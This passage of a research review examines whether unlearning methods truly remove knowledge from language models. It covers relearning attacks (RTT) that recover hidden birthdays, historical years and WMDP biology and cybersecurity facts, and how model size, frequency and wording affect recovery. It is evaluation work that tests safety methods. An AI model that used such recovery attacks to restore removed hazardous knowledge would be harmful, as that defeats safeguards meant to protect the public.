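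It is odd that a few duplicates had so much influence, and Deeb and Roger don't explain it. One would expect the opposite effect, because if a name has two birthdays, training on one should teach the model a wrong answer about the other. The corrected result was consistent over several runs of fine-tuning and unlearning, so it probably isn't a fluke. But it would be more convincing if somebody understood why the first version came out differently.

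### Shallow learning or isolated facts

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so later training can easily reverse it. On this view, unlearning removed the birthdays because the model had learned them only shallowly.

Another possibility is that the model stores random facts in isolation, since nothing connects one invented person's birthday to anything else. That might make a birthday easier to delete without disturbing other knowledge. It might also prevent RTT from working, because training on some birthdays would not help recover the others. In that case, the recovery rate could be low because the attack failed, with the facts still in the weights.

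A failure of the attack is unlikely, because RTT can recover hidden birthdays even though they are unrelated to each other. Training on some birthdays brought back others after RMU, and also in the experiment with frozen layers, where the birthdays must still have been in the weights.

Isolation may still make facts easier to delete, but the results for historical years are evidence against it being the main cause. Knowing the year Pac-Man came out barely helps in working out the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. If isolation were the main cause, recovery for years should fall between recovery for birthdays and recovery for school subjects, but it was about as high as for the other pretrained facts. The comparison is imperfect because famous events, unlike random birthdays, appear in many texts alongside related events.

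Shallow learning is the better of the two explanations, but it can't be the full explanation, because RMU failed on the same birthdays. Gradient difference and wrong-answer training act directly on the answer, whereas RMU scrambles activations. The choice of method mattered a great deal on this domain, and a study that tested only RMU would have missed two methods that worked.

One could test which explanation is right by mixing random birthdays into pretraining. If the birthdays became hard to remove, the way the model learned them would explain why they had been easy to remove before. If they were still easy to remove, their randomness would explain it.

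### Frequency and wording

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, came close to running that experiment. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies with randomly chosen details such as birthdays and employers. One group of biographies appeared ten times as often as the others in the training data. Krishnan and colleagues then made the models unlearn questions and answers about one detail at a time, and tested them by asking the questions and by giving them the start of a biography to complete.

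In the smallest model, gradient ascent on questions about employers pushed accuracy on those questions well below 20% for both common and rare biographies. But the model could still complete many of the biographies, and it kept about 20 points more accuracy on the common ones than on the rare ones. Training the model to answer "I don't know" barely affected its ability to complete them, and completion accuracy never fell below 98%.

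These facts were as random as the birthdays but partly survived unlearning, so random facts aren't necessarily easy to remove. The experiment doesn't directly test the birthday result, because the unlearning data contained only questions and there was no recovery attack.

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency for real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared close together in that text. The typical count for common facts was at least 100 times that for rare facts. The model forgot rare facts faster and more thoroughly.

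Frequency might therefore explain some of the gap between birthdays and historical years, since major events come up often in pretraining text. It explains the WMDP results less well. Details of pathogens and hacking tools are presumably much rarer than the dates of famous events, yet their recovery rates were also at least 88%.

The wording of the training text also matters. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on facts about invented people, varying only how the text presented the facts. They then unlearned some of the facts with either gradient ascent or task vectors. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to overfit the forget set, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model.

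As they made unlearning stronger, they measured each model's remaining knowledge of the forget set and the retain set. They summarized the resulting curve by the area under it. An area of 0.5 means the model loses both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, so unlearning isn't selective at all.

Facts became harder to unlearn if the model had seen them in three paraphrases rather than one. Paraphrasing only the retain set made unlearning easier, because the model retained that knowledge better. When Wu and colleagues paraphrased everything, the overall result improved.

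Mixing facts together had a larger effect. In one version, a single paragraph gave a man's birth year, job, wife and children, and the developer had to remove only one or two of these. The score fell to about 0.5 in nearly every case, from roughly 0.6 or more when each text held one fact. Removing whole paragraphs worked better, as did giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph.

By this standard, Random Birthdays was an easy case. Each fact was a short sentence about one person, and the retain set covered school subjects, which have nothing to do with birthdays. Pretraining text is more like the mixed paragraphs, since an encyclopedia article covers many facts at once. But pretraining also repeats most facts in many wordings, which helped in these experiments when all the facts were reworded. We can't say which effect is stronger in a real pretrained model. Wu and colleagues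 tested only fine-tuned facts, and their main experiments did not include a recovery attack.

### What follows for TOFU

Like Random Birthdays, TOFU uses invented facts that the model learns by fine-tuning. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, criticizes both TOFU and MUSE for testing only fine-tuned knowledge, since pretrained knowledge may be considerably harder or easier to unlearn.

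Low recovery on TOFU is therefore weak evidence that a method would remove what a model learned in pretraining. High recovery is more informative, because a method that can't remove even recently added facts will probably do no better on older ones, provided that the attack didn't just teach the model to do well on the quiz. TOFU is also the right kind of test for a company that fine-tuned a model on customer records and now has to delete some of them.

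The birthday result may not apply exactly to TOFU, because TOFU has twenty questions about each author and the answers are connected, but comparisons between TOFU and real facts support the same conclusion. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) tested eight methods both on TOFU and on real public figures whom the model knew from pretraining, and tuned each method with an automated search. Its score is the percentage of forget-set performance that unlearning removed, minus the percentage of retain-set performance that it destroyed, with negative results counted as zero.

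Seven of the eight methods scored lower on the real public figures than on TOFU. NPO fell from 43.0 to 8.5, and ATWU, which Yüce and colleagues developed, fell from 91.7 to 58.7. Only gradient difference rose, from 22.4 to 45.2. Most of ATWU's decline came from damage to other knowledge, since its retain-set loss grew from 3.5% to 22.7%. The two tests used different models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama for TOFU and the smaller Phi-3-Mini for the public figures, so the gap isn't due to the facts alone. The scores were measured before any attack.

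Benchmarks with fine-tuned knowledge also differ from one another. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) measured vocabulary similarity between the forget and retain sets on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was 0.96 for MUSE's news articles but at most 0.45 for TOFU.

Recovery has sometimes failed on real topics too. *Unlearning That Lasts* unlearned five topics, including Salem, and then gave the attacker the forget-set data for two. After 200 steps of relearning, the model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics. It answered 8 after 600 steps and 9 after 1,000, which is little recovery for a long attack. By contrast, a model unlearned with NPO and sharpness-aware minimization reached 58% in the paper's test of relearning on harmless data.

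This is a promising result for JensUn, the paper's own method, but the test is small. The five topics may also be so different that training on two of them would not reveal the rest even if the knowledge were intact. JensUn may also have side effects. When Yüce and colleagues ran it on TOFU, the model forgot more than with any other method, but its writing became repetitive, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 11% of the time. On the real public figures, its writing suffered much less, and the preference rate was 46.5%.

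Gains in robustness seem to transfer between domains in at least one case. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) tested UMU, an addition to existing unlearning methods, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. UMU reduced recovery on WMDP and MUSE when added to RMU, and on TOFU when added to each of the methods tested there. Recovery still rose as the attacker's data included more of the forgotten material.

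### Facts and skills

Hazardous knowledge includes skills as well as facts. Someone who wants to break into a computer network needs to write working code, which takes more than remembering the name of a tool.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that RTT can't test this, because practice on some programming exercises improves performance on the rest. Their filter also removed WMDP's skill-based questions, so their cybersecurity results are about facts, such as what a particular Linux security setting restricts.

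Skills might be harder to remove than facts because they draw on general abilities that the developer wants to keep. They might also be easier to break, since a long calculation fails if any step goes wrong. Both ideas are conjectures. Even if skills are easier to break, they may come back quickly once the faulty step works again.

Xu and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, unlearn mathematics. They used the same collection of mathematical problems as the forget set and for relearning. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), where the original model scored 80.1%.

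| Method and setting | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 1 request | 30.2% | 77.6% |
| Gradient ascent, 6 requests, low learning rate | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NPO, 6 requests, moderate learning rate | 71.8% | 75.7% |
| NPO, 100 requests | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The skill came back after a few unlearning requests but not after a hundred. This is not good evidence that unlearning removed the skill, because Xu and colleagues had no well-defined retain set for this task, so the heavily unlearned models may have lost most of their other abilities too.

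The recoveries are also hard to interpret because relearning gave the model more practice at mathematics. Some scores reflect more than skill. On a harder test with competition problems, the original model scored 9.0%, but it scored 24.1% after six NPO requests meant to remove mathematics. Unlearning is very unlikely to have taught the model mathematics, so it may have changed how the model presented its answers.

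Proud and Fram's Perl experiment is better evidence that unlearning can hide a skill, because eight examples are far too few to teach a programming language. UNDO's result on Korean suggests the opposite, based on a comparison with a model that had never learned the language. Most work on skills lacks such a comparison, though it matters more for skills than for facts because independent test questions aren't available for skills.

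### The models in the main studies

Most of the models in these studies have between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

| Study | Model size | Knowledge unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 7 billion | WMDP biology and cybersecurity |
| Hu and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | WMDP, TOFU, Harry Potter |
| Deeb and Roger | Mainly 8 billion | WMDP, years, school subjects, birthdays |
| Che and colleagues | 8 billion | WMDP biology |
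| *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* | 8 billion | WMDP biology and cybersecurity |
| *Not All Change Is Damage* | 3 billion | TOFU, WMDP, MUSE |
| Proud and Fram | 67 million to 8 billion | Several capabilities, including Perl |
| Xu and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | Paper abstracts, code, mathematics |
| Fan, Wang and colleagues | 8 and 14 billion | WMDP biology |
| RepSelect | 8 to 15.7 billion | Five targets, from hazardous biology to flattery |

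Because the largest RepSelect model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, the 14-billion-parameter models are arguably larger in practice.

### Why size could matter in either direction

Unlearning could be harder in larger models because they have room to store the same fact in several places. A method might disable one copy and leave others for an attacker to find. This is conjecture, since none of the main studies counted copies. Larger models also learn more rare facts in pretraining and may be better at inferring a missing fact from related ones.

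The opposite conjecture is that larger models keep different pieces of knowledge further apart, so that a developer can remove one with less damage to the rest. Yüce and colleagues define a quantity that makes this idea more precise. For a set $A$ of words in the forget set, the retain conflict is

$$\kappa(A) = \min_{\theta} \left[ R(\theta) - R^* + \sum_{i \in A} \left( \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min} \right) \right].$$

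Here $R(\theta)$ is the retain loss with weights $\theta$, and $R^*$ is the lowest retain loss the model can reach. The forget loss on word $i$ is $\ell_i(\theta)$, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest value it can take. The conflict is near zero if some setting of the weights suppresses every word in $A$ while performing almost perfectly on the retain set, and large if no setting does both.

A larger model has more ways to satisfy both demands, so the conflict may be smaller, though the formula doesn't guarantee it. A conflict of zero would mean only that some weights give the right outputs, and those weights could still contain the facts in hidden form.

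### The same method at several sizes

Scores measured before an attack support the idea that model size helps. Yüce and colleagues ran three methods on TOFU with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. All three concentrate unlearning on particular words in the forget set but choose those words differently.

| Method | Forgetting, 1 billion | Forgetting, 8 billion | Damage, 1 billion | Damage, 8 billion |
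|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 50.0% | 66.8% | 8.5% | 4.8% |
| SatImp | 64.7% | 78.6% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| ATWU | 84.4% | 95.2% | 6.3% | 3.5% |

Each method removed more knowledge and did less damage in the larger model, as one would expect if knowledge is easier to separate in larger models, at least for recently fine-tuned facts.

Krishnan and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern when they compared GPT-2 models of 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, averaging over four kinds of biographical detail and three random seeds. Gradient ascent was better at stopping larger models from answering questions, but those models kept more of their ability to complete the biographies. The pattern was similar for SimNPO.

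These two findings are compatible. A larger model may learn more precisely when to withhold an answer, which improves its score on the questions and leaves more of the knowledge in place. If so, tests without an attack would become more misleading as models grow. But the largest model that Krishnan and colleagues trained from scratch is about 40 times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter models in the main studies, so this is a guess about larger models.

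Glarou and Jaggi found that model size, up to about 1 billion parameters, had little effect on how much RMU slowed relearning. The most useful figures for larger models come from Xu and colleagues, who used the same methods and learning rates on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten abstracts and code after unlearning and then after relearning.

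| Learning rate | Gradient ascent, 8 billion | Gradient ascent, 14 billion | NPO, 8 billion | NPO, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.1% → 73.2% | 75.2% → 77.2% | 71.9% → 77.2% | 76.2% → 77.6% |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0% → 77.2% | 48.4% → 77.0% | 70.3% → 80.1% | 75.3% → 78.6% |
| $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0% → 0.2% | 2.3% → 4.5% | 20.6% → 43.6% | 30.1% → 45.2% |

At the lowest learning rate, gradient ascent wiped out the smaller model's accuracy but had little effect on the larger one's. Anyone who reused the smaller model's settings would conclude that the method doesn't work at 14 billion parameters. Researchers therefore have to repeat the tuning at each size, or they will be comparing how well the settings fit each model.

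Size made much less difference after relearning. At the two lower learning rates, both models returned to between 73% and 80%. At the highest rate, NPO left them at 43.6% and 45.2%, but they had also lost much of their accuracy on the retain set. In another of Xu and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent at a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-6}$ reduced the accuracy of three smaller models, one with 3 billion parameters and two with 8 billion, to below 2%, and relearning brought all three back to at least their original accuracy.

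None of this suggests that recovery gets harder between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The comparison is imperfect because the models come from different families and because the attacker trained on the forget set itself, which may have taught the models some of the answers. Fan, Wang and colleagues' NPO model recovered after training on unrelated tasks, which is cleaner evidence that knowledge can remain hidden at 14 billion parameters.

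### Above 14 billion parameters

Xu and colleagues say that much larger models and full production systems still need testing. Developers already publish the weights of models many times larger than 14 billion parameters, so the main studies don't cover the models that most concern regulators.

The trend in those studies suggests that unlearning will probably still hide knowledge rather than remove it in larger models. But the trend covers only a few sizes, mixes model families and includes few methods, so the result could change at 70 billion parameters or more. It is also unclear whether a method such as RepSelect, which did well on models of 8 billion parameters and somewhat above, would keep its advantage at that size. A thorough search for good settings also takes more compute on larger models, so studies of them are more likely to rely on borrowed settings.

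Multiple-choice tests will also need higher baselines, because large models in O'Brien and colleagues' tests guessed well from WMDP's answer options alone. Pretraining a model of the same size on filtered data, to serve as a control, would be very expensive.

RTT on historical years avoids most of that expense, because it leaves little room for guessing. A researcher could run it on several sizes from one model family, tuning the methods separately for each size and applying the same limit on how much ability a model may lose. If recovery rates stayed near 88%, that would settle the objection about size for the methods tested. If they fell steadily as the models got larger, and the models remained useful, that would mean results from 8-billion-parameter models had made unlearning look worse than it is.
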